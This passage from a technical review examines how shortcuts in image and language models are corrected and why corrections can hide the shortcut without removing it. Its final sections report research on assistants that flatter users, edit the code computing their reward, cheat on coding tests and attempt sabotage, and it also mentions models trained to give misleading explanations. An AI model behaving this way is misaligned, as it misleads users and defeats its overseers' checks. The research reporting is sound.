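Alavi's method, PEEL, measures how much each possible edit changes the model's score. It then checks a sample of the edited images for damage to the core feature and retrains on the edits that pass. A variant suggests edits by comparing the model's mistakes with its most confident correct answers. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) instead trains a small detector to find several shortcuts without labels for the cues. Alavi compared these methods on UrbanCars.

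| Method | Information about the cues | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 20.0% |
| PEEL variant, generated edits | None | 72.0% |
| Group DRO | Group labels | 80.5% |
| DFR | Group labels | 86.9% |
| ShortcutProbe | None | 88.5% |
| PEEL, exact edits | A list of suitable edits | 94.1% |

These large improvements show that two cues can be corrected together. But PEEL's best result depends on software that can swap the background or the object perfectly, which is possible because the researchers assembled the images from separate parts. With edits from a generative model, the result was much lower and ranged from 64.8% to 76.8% between runs. Across the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits had changed the type of background. On CelebA, generated edits brought no improvement. ShortcutProbe did well on UrbanCars but did not help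 on Spawrious, a collection of images of dogs against different backgrounds.

Nobody labelled images in these comparisons, but a specialist could check whether an edit had damaged the core feature. Such checks matter most when some cues remain uncorrected. In the Waterbirds test with watermarks, Alavi deliberately let through some edits that had changed the bird to the other class but kept the old label. With only the background corrected, an error rate of 5% lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. With both cues corrected, worst-group accuracy was still 85.9% at an error rate of 10%.

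Cues can also be harder to find when a model uses several of them. When Alavi's network used eight cues, changing one rarely changed its answer, because the other seven still supported the original answer. A search for edits that changed the answer found nothing in three of five runs, while a search based on changes in the score found all eight cues. Counterfactual images also depend on a changed answer, so they might be a poor way to find shortcuts in a model that has many. In one run on Waterbirds, the watermark was found only after the background had been corrected, which is a good reason to inspect the model again after each correction.

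## How a model can satisfy the labels and keep the shortcut

A model can fit every expert label and still use the shortcut. The corrective images may never have contradicted it, or the network may have memorised them individually. An explanation penalty can change the saliency maps much more than the predictions. Inspecting the model again after a correction therefore helps only if the inspection can distinguish a shortcut that is gone from one that is harder to see. Test scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to the labels, so a correction can seem to work even when the experts' judgements added nothing.

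### Corrective images that lack the cue

An obvious remedy for a hospital tag is to collect X-rays without tags and fine-tune the model on those. A small linear model shows why this can fail. Let the score for "waterbird" be

f = w_s·s + w_c·c

where c is the core feature (+1 for a waterbird's body, −1 for a landbird's) and s is the cue (+1 for water, −1 for land, 0 for a plain background). The label y is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. The usual loss is log(1 + e^(−yf)), and its gradient on the cue's weight is

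∂loss/∂w_s = −y · s · q, with q = 1/(1 + e^(yf))

Here q is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. Training moves w_s against the gradient, so the effect of an image depends on its background:

- If the background matches the bird (s = y), training raises w_s.
- If the image is a counterexample (s = −y), training lowers w_s.
- If the background is plain (s = 0), the gradient is zero and w_s stays where it was, however many such images there are.

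Suppose w_s = 3 and w_c = 1, so the model calls a waterbird on land a landbird. With a step size of 1, one training step on that image changes w_s to 2.12 and w_c to 1.88. A second step changes them to 1.56 and 2.44, and the model then classifies the image correctly. Training on a waterbird with a plain background instead takes 19 steps to correct the same error, because the model already classifies the plain image correctly, so q starts small and shrinks as w_c grows. This training also leaves w_s at 3, so the model would still misclassify a waterbird on land that was half hidden, with c = 0.5. A third step on the original waterbird on land would have been enough to classify the half-hidden one correctly too.

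*LEVI* (Roh, Liu and colleagues, 2024) states the result for s = 0 as a lemma, credited to Xue and colleagues. It adds that the new images can contain a cue of their own, in which case the model uses both the old cue and the new one. In its tests on film and product recommendations, a fine-tuned language model did worse on shifted data than either the original model or one trained from scratch on the new data. A hospital that collected all its untagged X-rays on one new scanner would run a similar risk.

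### Moving the cue instead of removing it

Real networks are not linear, and training on images without the cue can still change layers that process it. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues tested what happens in practice using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They added a 3×3-pixel box to 60% of the training images, in a position that indicated the class. They then fine-tuned the network on 2,500 images without boxes.

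The table gives accuracy on four versions of the test images. For the last column, the researchers kept the box but replaced the photograph behind it with a random one, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the box. A model that ignored the box would score about 10% there.

| Fine-tuning | No box | Box in the usual position | Box in a random position | Box on a random photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
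| Whole network, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Whole network, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Lubana and colleagues' method | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

Ordinary fine-tuning scored best on images without boxes, but its accuracy fell by more than 50 points when the box moved, and its predictions mostly still followed the box when the photograph changed. A test set with the cue removed would have ranked both versions of whole-network fine-tuning above the correction that worked.

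The last-layer result is not a fair test of Deep Feature Reweighting. That method normally uses balanced groups, which include counterexamples, but none of these 2,500 images had a box.

A large learning rate did remove the reliance on the box, but accuracy without the box was then often poor. Lubana and colleagues explain that such large steps amount to training from scratch, for which 2,500 images are too few. With the medium rate, fine-tuning worked better when the shortcut had been stronger. After training with boxes in 90% of the images, accuracy with randomly placed boxes was 49.6%, compared with 23.6% for the weaker shortcut. This is probably because the network with the weaker shortcut could already recognise most objects without a box, so the new images gave it little to correct.

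Their own method, Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning, starts from an observation about averages of two networks. After ordinary fine-tuning with a small or medium rate, any weighted average of the old and new parameters still classified images with boxes well. The researchers conjecture that when such averages perform badly, the two networks must rely on different features. Their loss therefore has three parts:

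1. The ordinary loss on the images without boxes.
2. A penalty that pushes the loss of a randomly chosen average, measured on images with boxes, up towards 1. This drives the new network away from the old one.
3. A penalty on the difference between each class's average internal features with and without boxes. This steers the network towards ignoring the box.

The method needs both the original and the clean images, and someone has to know which images contain the cue. It also worked less well on a harder task with 100 classes, where the box's colour and position together indicated the class. When 90% of the training images had boxes, the corrected network still followed the box on 46.0% of the random photographs.

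### The same images with and without the cue

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, directly compared counterexamples with cue-free images. They added a faint 4×4 marker to the automobile images in CIFAR-10 during part of the training. Afterwards, adding the marker to other test images changed 33.5% of the network's predictions, up from 1.2% before training with the marker.

The researchers then continued training with a small set of corrective images. About half were clean images of automobiles, and the rest were correctly labelled images of other objects with the marker. One control used the same images without the marker, and another used random images. The table shows how much each set reduced the share of changed predictions, in percentage points.

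| Corrective images | Counterexamples | Same images, no marker | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| 50 | 23.4 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| 200 | 27.7 | 7.8 | 8.1 |

Using twenty times as many cue-free images did not improve results further, as the linear model would predict. The small gain in both controls may come from the 5,000 other images that the researchers replayed in every pass through the data. Counterexamples, however, became more effective as their number grew, and 25 marked images removed most of the reliance on the marker. Accuracy on automobiles rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. The marker still changed about 10% of predictions after 50 corrective images and about 6% after 200.

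Zhang and colleagues also applied the same updates to a network that had never learned the shortcut, and its overall accuracy never fell by more than one point. They knew the cue in advance and could paste it wherever they chose. A hospital could do the same with a tag but not with a scanner's colour cast.

### A thin layer over the old skill

Most of a network's old computation may remain even when fine-tuning changes its answers. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, trained small transformers to count letters in strings, with far more training on the letter a than on b. They then fine-tuned the networks to count b. In many of the fine-tuning strings, b occurred exactly once more than a, so a network could count the a's and add one. Networks with too little earlier training on b did well only on strings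 where this relation held.

The researchers found that the change, which they call a "wrapper", was small and concentrated in a few places. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count a's and damaged the new skill. A linear classifier could still recover the number of a's from the network's intermediate layers.

They saw something similar in a model that wrote short children's stories. They fine-tuned it to stop writing plot twists, then trained it on stories with twists again. With one of their methods, the share of its stories with a twist rose from 12% to 56% in the first 30 steps of this retraining. A model that had never seen twists also started at 12% but reached only 31%, so the first model had kept the capability in a form that a little training could bring back.

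Jain and colleagues did not use expert labels or try to correct image classifiers, so applying their findings to such corrections is an inference. If a correction only suppresses the shortcut without removing it, later fine-tuning could bring it back, particularly on images where the cue predicts the class again. A hospital that updates its corrected X-ray model every year should probably repeat the shortcut tests each time.

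Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, give much weaker evidence that a shortcut persisted in an X-ray network. They found an attention head (a component that controls which parts of an image the network combines) that focused on corner text in 123 of 200 X-rays. After they fine-tuned every layer, it still did so in 121 of the 123, or 98.4%. This was ordinary fine-tuning, with no labels or counterexamples to discourage the use of the text, so it doesn't show that a correction failed.

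The head may not have been part of a shortcut. The researchers found it in a network trained on everyday photographs, before the network had learned anything about disease, so the head may just respond to high contrast. Removing it from an X-ray classifier changed 4.9% of predictions for images where it had focused on the text and 5.2% for the others (p = 0.340). Removing three heads changed 9.8% and 11.7% (p = 0.532). Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network also carry the information from the text, but the figures would be the same if the classifier didn't use the text. A direct test would be to change the text and check whether the diagnosis changes.

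### Memorising the corrected cases

A network with enough parameters can learn each counterexample to the cue as an exception. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained models of different sizes on Waterbirds and on the CelebA task of recognising blond hair. They weighted the images so that every group counted equally. The table gives the error rate in the worst group.

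| Model | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, large networks | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds, small model | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, large models | 0% | 42.4% at best |

The models that fit every label did worst on new images from the rare groups. But they had lower average test error than the small models, so they looked better by the usual measure.

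Sagawa and colleagues argue that a large network keeps the shortcut when doing so leaves it fewer examples to memorise. If the background matches the bird in 98% of 800 photographs, a model that uses the background has to memorise the 16 exceptions. If the bird is too small or blurred to recognise in 5% of the photographs, a model that uses the bird has to memorise 40. A large network can reach zero training loss either way, and training seems to favour the solution with less to memorise, which here is the background. A small network can't memorise the 16 exceptions, and getting them wrong adds a lot to the loss because they are given extra weight, so it has to use the bird.

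Simulations supported this account. Large models did worse than small ones on the worst group only when the majority groups were big enough and the cue was informative enough compared with the core feature. When all groups were the same size, the large models did better.

The explanation also suggests a remedy, discarding majority images instead of giving the exceptions more weight. With only a few majority images left, relying on the background no longer spares the model much memorising. A large model trained this way on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small one trained on all of it. Reweighting and discarding can have very different effects on a large network, even when they make the background equally predictive of the class.

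You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, looked for where a network stores such exceptions. Their ResNet-50 correctly classified 47.8% of landbirds on water in the Waterbirds training set and 35.7% in the test set. For waterbirds on land, accuracy fell from 69.6% to 57.0%. Accuracy on the majority groups differed by less than 1.5 points between the two sets, so the network had apparently memorised some of the minority images.

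The researchers then switched off up to three of the network's channels, each of which detects one kind of pattern. Training accuracy shifted by up to 12.0 points in the minority groups but by no more than 2.2 in the majority groups. Test accuracy stayed relatively stable, as it should if the channels stored individual training images. But the largest shift was only 22 of the 184 training images of landbirds on water. A group with accuracy near 50% also probably has many images close to the decision boundary, where almost any damage to the network would change some answers. The results from You and colleagues therefore suggest, but don't establish, that a few channels do most of the memorising.

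Developers can check for memorisation by keeping some corrected cases out of training. If experts have found 50 X-rays that the model misread because of a tag, the developers might retrain on 40 and test on the other 10. A large network can score perfectly on the 40 without learning anything about the disease, so that score means very little.

### Better maps, much the same behaviour

Explanation penalties carry a different risk, because they reward a network for how its saliency maps look. Dembinsky and colleagues measured both the maps and the behaviour in tests with clothing pictures. One penalty discouraged highlighting outside the clothing, and another rewarded maps that matched the clothing's outline. These penalties increased the share of highlighting that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy with random cues rose by at most 1.6 points, well below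 the best gain from the clothing-only training views.

Those views changed what the network could learn from. They produced the clearest shift from the cue to the clothing when the cue was a patch or a background, but they improved the maps only modestly. Someone who chose between the corrections by their maps would often have picked the less effective one.

The penalties acted on gradients, and the improvement was clearest in gradient-based maps. It was weaker and less consistent in maps made by hiding parts of the image and recording how the output changes. Even small penalty weights changed the gradient-based maps, and larger weights made little further difference.

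A gradient map can improve while the model's answers barely change. Suppose the score is 3 × cue + 1 × clothing. The absolute gradients are 3 and 1, so a quarter of the highlighting falls on the clothing. Adding 5 × (p₁ − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels on the clothing, raises the clothing's total absolute gradient to 11 and its share of the highlighting to 11/14, or 79%. But neighbouring pixels usually have almost the same brightness, so the new term is close to zero and the answers hardly change. Nobody has shown that these networks did exactly this, but a penalty based on shares of the highlighting allows it.

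Dembinsky and colleagues also tested whether each map identified the parts of the image that mattered to the network, by changing the image bit by bit and checking whether the highlighted parts affected the output most. When a corner patch matched the class 95% of the time, combining all their corrections improved accuracy with random patches, made the network rely more on the clothing and moved the maps towards it. But the maps became less accurate descriptions of the network. The researchers suggest that the maps had moved further towards the clothing than the network's behaviour had, which made the correction look more complete than it was.

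These networks were trained with the penalties from the start, so the results don't show how well the same penalties would repair a finished model. In the comparison by Friedrich and colleagues, four of six methods worked when added after the network had learned the shortcut. A correction can also improve both the maps and the model's behaviour. CRAYON-Attention, which acts on saliency maps, greatly improved worst-group accuracy. But better maps alone can't show whether the behaviour has improved too.

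People can also produce misleading explanations on purpose. Dembinsky and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers changed explanations without changing a model's behaviour to match. Some made small adversarial changes to the input, and others trained models to give misleading explanations. Examples of this research include *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) and *Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations can be manipulated* (2021). Developers who add an explanation penalty don't intend to deceive anyone, but their training also rewards the appearance of the explanation. A developer who has trained a model to produce acceptable maps therefore can't offer those maps as independent evidence in an audit.

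### Gains that do not depend on the labels

A correction can also improve a model's behaviour on a hard test even if the experts' judgements contribute nothing to the gain. The clearest example comes from visual question answering, where models answer questions about pictures. These models often rely on which answers are common for a type of question and pay little attention to the picture. The VQA-CPv2 benchmark exposes this by using different distributions of answers in the training and test sets.

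Two methods, HINT and SCR, seemed to help by training models to use the image regions that people consider important. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested whether the choice of regions mattered by repeating the training with random importance scores and with reversed scores, which trained the model to use the irrelevant regions. The table gives accuracy on VQA-CPv2 and on the related VQAv2, where the common answers are the same in training and testing.

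| Regions used for training | VQA-CPv2, HINT | VQA-CPv2, SCR | VQAv2, HINT | VQAv2, SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Chosen by people | 48.2% | 49.1% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% | 60.3% | 59.1% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 59.5% | 61.4% |
| Random, new in every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% | 59.4% | 61.5% |

On VQA-CPv2, the human judgements made no detectable difference. The versions of each method also tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, with about 90% agreement or more. Without the random controls, a gain of eight or nine points would have seemed to come from the annotators' judgements.

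Shrestha and colleagues argue that any of these penalties makes the training answers harder to fit, which weakens the model's tendency to give the common answer. Accuracy on the VQA-CPv2 training set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. Weakening this tendency helps when the common answers change between training and test and hurts when they don't, which is consistent with the losses on VQAv2.

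To test this explanation, the researchers used a penalty that needs no annotations and pushes the model's score for every possible answer towards zero. For the correct answer, with probability p, the combined loss is −log p − log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5. For a wrong answer, both terms push p towards zero. The correct answer can still score highest, but the model can't become very confident in it. The model reached 48.2% on VQA-CPv2 when they applied the penalty to every training example, and 48.9% when they applied it to only 1% of them.

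Models trained on the human judgements relied on a relevant region more often than models trained on irrelevant or random judgements. But the region that most influenced the answer was among the three most relevant in only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

Some corrections do depend on the labels. In Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, for example, accuracy fell to chance when a random teacher judged the generated images. But some of the masks that Friedrich and colleagues placed arbitrarily also raised accuracy, so accuracy can improve regardless of the labels in tasks other than answering questions about pictures.

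### Telling removal from concealment

Four tests can catch most of these failures. Two examine the corrected model, and two examine where the improvement came from.

| Test | Result if the correction worked | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the cue | Accuracy stays close to its level without the cue | Accuracy falls |
| Show the cue alone | The model does no better than guessing | The model gives the class that the cue used to indicate |
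| Repeat the correction with random labels | The gain mostly disappears | The gain stays about the same |
| Spend the same budget without the expert information | The gain is clearly smaller | The gain is about the same |

Randomising the cue is the most useful single test, because it measures the harm the shortcut would do. The test has to include images where the cue points to the wrong class. In the CIFAR-10 test with boxes, removing the cue hid the problem. For a hospital tag, the test can be as simple as pasting tags from each hospital onto X-rays from the others and counting how many diagnoses change.

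Showing the cue alone can reveal reliance on it that a strong core feature would otherwise hide. Dembinsky and colleagues put the cue on a plain background of average colour. When the cue was the background, they also filled in the area where the clothing had been, since its outline could have revealed the class. They then ran the opposite test, showing only the clothing, which was the core feature. Both results matter, because a correction that makes a network worse at everything will also make it worse at using the cue. But these plain images are unlike anything in ordinary training, so the network's response may be hard to interpret. Lubana and colleagues avoided this problem by putting the cue on a photograph of another class.

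The random labels should match the real ones in number and form. If radiologists masked a tenth of each X-ray, the control should mask the same fraction in arbitrary places, with the same penalty and the same search for good settings. The difference between the two results shows how much the radiologists' judgements contributed. If random labels produce the same gain, it may still be useful, but it doesn't justify paying radiologists for labels.

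An equal-budget comparison shows whether a simpler method would have done as well. Zhang and colleagues' control is a good example because the images, labels and training time were identical and only the marker differed. A correction based on masks could fairly be compared with training for the same number of extra steps, or with training on the counterexamples that the annotators could have found or made in the same time.

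Developers can run the first two tests only on a cue they know about and can change. Each test covers only that cue, and suppressing one cue can make the model rely more on another, so developers should run both tests on every cue they can name, including those they never tried to correct.

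## Human corrections of shortcuts in language models

Many spurious cues in text have no location that an annotator could mark, the way they could draw a box around a hospital tag in an image. Some cues are relations between two sentences, and in an assistant the cue can be a feature of the model's own answer. People have therefore corrected language models mainly by rewriting texts and by judging the models' internal features. For assistants, much of the corrective signal comes from reward models and automatic checks instead of experts.

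### Word overlap and agreement

In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In the usual training datasets, a hypothesis that repeats most of the premise's words tends to be entailed, so a model can treat word overlap as a sign of entailment. Such a model would decide that "The nurse thanked the doctor" entails "The doctor thanked the nurse". Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, describe this as a known shortcut of BERT, a widely used pretrained language model.

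An assistant can learn to agree with users as a shortcut to high reward. Developers show people pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and then train the assistant to score well on it. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to reward agreement. Suppose it gives 2 points for being correct and 3 for agreeing. When a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an answer that agrees scores 3 and one that corrects the mistake scores 2.

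This habit is called sycophancy. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) count it as a form of reward hacking, earning a high reward without doing what the developers wanted. Unlike an image classifier, which can use a cue only when it occurs in the input, an assistant can put agreement into every answer, so training makes the cue itself more common.

### Rewriting a text to change its label

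For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to edit film reviews. The workers had to reverse the sentiment of each review, keep it coherent and change nothing unnecessary. They spent about five minutes on each edit and earned $0.65 for it. The researchers checked the edits and rejected about 2%. The final training set contained 1,707 pairs of original and edited reviews.

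Suppose horror films mostly get bad reviews. An editor who makes one of these reviews positive might change "dull" to "gripping" but leave "horror" alone. "Horror" then appears once with each label, so it no longer predicts the label within the pair. The editor doesn't have to notice the cue, which is an advantage over group labels. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation instead adds images in which the cue has changed but the label has not.

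The table compares models trained on 3,400 reviews, either all original or half original and half edited. The Bi-LSTM is an older kind of network that the researchers trained from scratch. The last three columns show results from tests on other sources.

| Model | Training reviews | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM | Original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 65.9% | 55.3% | 78.0% |
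| Bi-LSTM | Half edited | 81.5% | 92.0% | 82.7% | 68.7% | 86.2% |
| BERT | Original | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| BERT | Half edited | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

The gain on edited reviews matters less, because the same pool of workers wrote the edits for training and testing. The gains on text from other sources are better evidence, and they appeared in 14 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of model. They were much smaller for BERT than for the Bi-LSTM, probably because BERT's pretraining data already included many texts in which the cues did not hold.

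Kaushik and colleagues also deleted the edited words from the training reviews, leaving text compatible with either label. A Bi-LSTM trained on this text still classified 60.2% of the original test reviews correctly, so the text contained cues to the label. In a simple linear classifier, "horror" and "romantic" were among the strongest predictors after training on the original or the edited reviews alone, but not after training on both.

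The comparison uses equal numbers of reviews, but ordinary reviews were plentiful and edited ones cost more to obtain. BERT trained on 19,000 ordinary reviews reached 88.3% accuracy on the edited test reviews. Adding the 1,707 edited reviews to the training data raised this to 93.9% and left accuracy on original reviews at 93.2%. The researchers did not report results on Amazon, Twitter or Yelp for these larger training sets, so it's unclear whether the edits would still have helped there.

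Results for inference were weaker. BERT trained on 8,300 sentence pairs, including edited ones, scored 67.1% on edited test pairs, against 55.4% when trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. On ordinary test pairs, the scores were 73.5% and 77.8% respectively. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested models trained on edited pairs on other inference datasets. The edited pairs gave no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data and could make models less robust to challenging examples. Writing a new pair probably takes a crowdworker about as long as editing one, so Huang and colleagues saw no obvious value in paying for edits for training, although they still recommended them for tests.

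### The features that editors leave alone

Joshi and He explain why the edits can help less than hoped. When an editor flips the label y (+1 or −1) but leaves a feature u unchanged, the original text contributes y·u to the correlation between feature and label, and its edited twin contributes −y·u, so the two cancel. This neutralises "horror", but it also neutralises any core feature that the editor happened not to change.

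If a premise describes two children eating pizza and the hypothesis says that two children are eating, an editor can turn entailment into contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the edits make the number seem as irrelevant to the label as a spurious cue. Joshi and He prove for a linear model that when the edited features carry too little of the information that determines the label, training on the edits gives larger errors than training on unedited data, even though the model no longer uses the spurious cue.

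They then sorted real edits by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a more extensively pretrained version of BERT, on one type at a time. Every training set had 1,400 examples. The columns show accuracy on test examples with each type of edit.

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Quantity changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
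| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on inserted words improved performance on insertions by 4.4 points but reduced it on negation by 14.3. Training on replaced phrases did less harm, probably because this category is broad enough to include many of the others. In a question-answering task, however, training on one type of edit improved performance on several others.

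When Joshi and He kept the number of examples at 1,400 but included more types of edit, accuracy on a different inference collection rose. More examples from the same editing process helped less, and beyond about 2,000, ordinary data did better. The effect of the edits also depended on the starting model. On that other collection, the edits made a negligible difference to BERT, which scored 60.2% with them and 59.7% without, while RoBERTa scored lower with them, at 70.0% compared with 73.8%.

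The edits also strengthened cues that the researchers already knew about. Inserting "not" is an easy way to write a contradiction, and in the edited data an even larger share of the hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions. On examples from another collection where a negation word did not signal contradiction, a model trained on the edits reached 55.7% accuracy, while one trained on ordinary pairs reached 63.3%. The link between high word overlap and entailment, the field's standard example of a text shortcut, also became stronger. Both models scored below 10% on a test of non-entailed pairs with high overlap.

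One remedy is to ask editors for different kinds of change. When two editors rewrote the same film review, their changes overlapped by only about 25% on average, so several versions of one text might cover more of its core features. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used software to generate looser rewrites with more varied wording, and in some settings these worked better than the human edits for classifying sentiment.

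If someone already knows the cue, labelling it may be easier than rewriting every text. *Influence Tuning* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2021) uses such labels in a penalty on the influence of training examples. For a chosen text, the method compares two sets of training texts with the same class label, one with the chosen text's cue and one without it. The penalty is the squared difference between the two sets' average influences on the model's prediction. This method can handle cues that an annotator cannot highlight, such as sentence length. It clearly outperformed adversarial training in controlled tests.

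### Sixty-seven features in a biography classifier

People can also correct a text classifier without counterexamples. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. Deep Feature Reweighting could not have balanced the four groups, because the data included no female professors or male nurses.

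Their method, SHIFT, works in four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the language model's activations, rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions, called features, are usually easier to interpret than neurons.
2. For each feature, the software estimates how much the classifier's loss would change if the feature were set to zero. It keeps the features with the largest effects, which in this experiment were 67.
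3. A person judges each feature. The person sees passages from a general text collection that activate it strongly, and the words whose probabilities change most when it is removed.
4. The software sets the features judged irrelevant to zero. Developers can then retrain the classifier on the original data.

Marks and colleagues judged the 67 features themselves and rejected 55, including some that promoted words associated with women. The table gives accuracy on biographies with all four groups equally represented. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender under the old pairing, so 50% is ideal.

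| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With only 67 human judgements, the correction carried over to male nurses and female professors, whom the classifier had never seen in training, and nearly matched training on balanced data. Human judgement did as well on average as an automatic choice based on gender labels, and better on the worst-performing group. The researchers tried to judge neurons the same way but gave up because almost none were interpretable.

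Retraining on the same male professors and female nurses slightly lowered the gender score, probably because the remaining features carried little information about gender. In Enouen and Galhotra's bird classifier, similar retraining brought the shortcut back.

The conditions were favourable in other ways. The judges knew the dataset and its cue, and the test involved only two professions and a tiny language model with 70 million parameters. Marks and colleagues report that their autoencoders failed to capture 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and nobody can judge a cue that lies in the uncaptured part. The experiment also did not test whether the correction weakened any cue other than gender.

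### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

A related method prevents a model from learning an unwanted pattern. When developers fine-tune a language model to write insecure code, it can also start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. One explanation is that every training example suggests a malicious author, so the model learns to write like one. If so, the malicious persona is spuriously correlated with the coding task.

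Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). Software extracts directions from the model's activations using either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. A person reads texts that strongly activate each direction and selects the directions that represent the unwanted concept. The software then projects these directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model can't learn to rely on them. The directions play the same role as concept activation vectors in image networks.

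*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a coding model with 32 billion parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning, 4.0% of the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. CAFT reduced this to 0.5% with principal components and to 2.4% with autoencoder features. The correction therefore generalised to questions unrelated to the training data. However, the questions came from only eight prompts, and 4.0% of the 800 answers would be only 32.

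CAFT also weakened the skill that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of insecure code on the coding test from 39.9% to 93.9%, while the two versions of CAFT raised it to 84.8% and 87.3%, or about 83% and 88% of the full gain. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that removing a direction deletes the concept even where the model needs it for the task. Projection in image networks had the same weakness.

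The correction can weaken if training continues. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested another method that blocked learning along a direction found with labels from an AI judge. Misalignment rose from 0.6% after one pass through the data to 3.3% after two. They think the model had learned to represent the persona along other directions.

### Whether assistants unlearn related behaviour

Developers can't mark every way an assistant might earn reward improperly, so it matters whether training against one affects the others. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an early experiment on this, Denison and colleagues trained an assistant on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, starting with answers that flattered the user's political views. A later task gave the assistant access to the code that calculated its reward. Some models trained only on the earlier tasks edited this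 code, though rarely.

The researchers then retrained a model not to cheat on the early tasks. Afterwards, it tampered with its reward less often but did not stop, so the correction partly generalised to a related behaviour it had not targeted. The rewards and penalties came from automated scoring, not from experts marking individual answers.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study, researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it in some of the company's real coding environments. The model learned to cheat, and also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks, where the model uses tools to work through a job.

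This resembles the failure of cue-free images. An ordinary chat has no program tests to cheat, so a model can learn to behave well there and still cheat when tests are available. This is an inference, but it fits the study's finding that more varied safety training worked better. Preventing the cheating also worked, as did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, which stopped the habit from spreading into wider misbehaviour. The safety training again relied on a reward model to score the answers. Neither study tested expert labels on individual cases, so both are only indirect evidence of how well such labels would generalise.

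Wang and colleagues hypothesise that a model trained on one kind of reward hacking can learn a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator instead of doing the task, which would explain why the behaviour spreads. They also note that each source of reward has its own weaknesses. A program that checks only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning, and an AI judge passes its biases on to the model it scores. Replacing experts with either therefore changes which errors go unnoticed.

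### Corrections without human labels

Three methods from 2026 try to avoid human labels altogether. The simplest is spectral truncation, which Sun and Troitskii (2026) introduced in *Shortcuts in the Tail*. It subtracts each weight matrix of the original model from the corresponding matrix of the fine-tuned one and splits the difference into components:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_original = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

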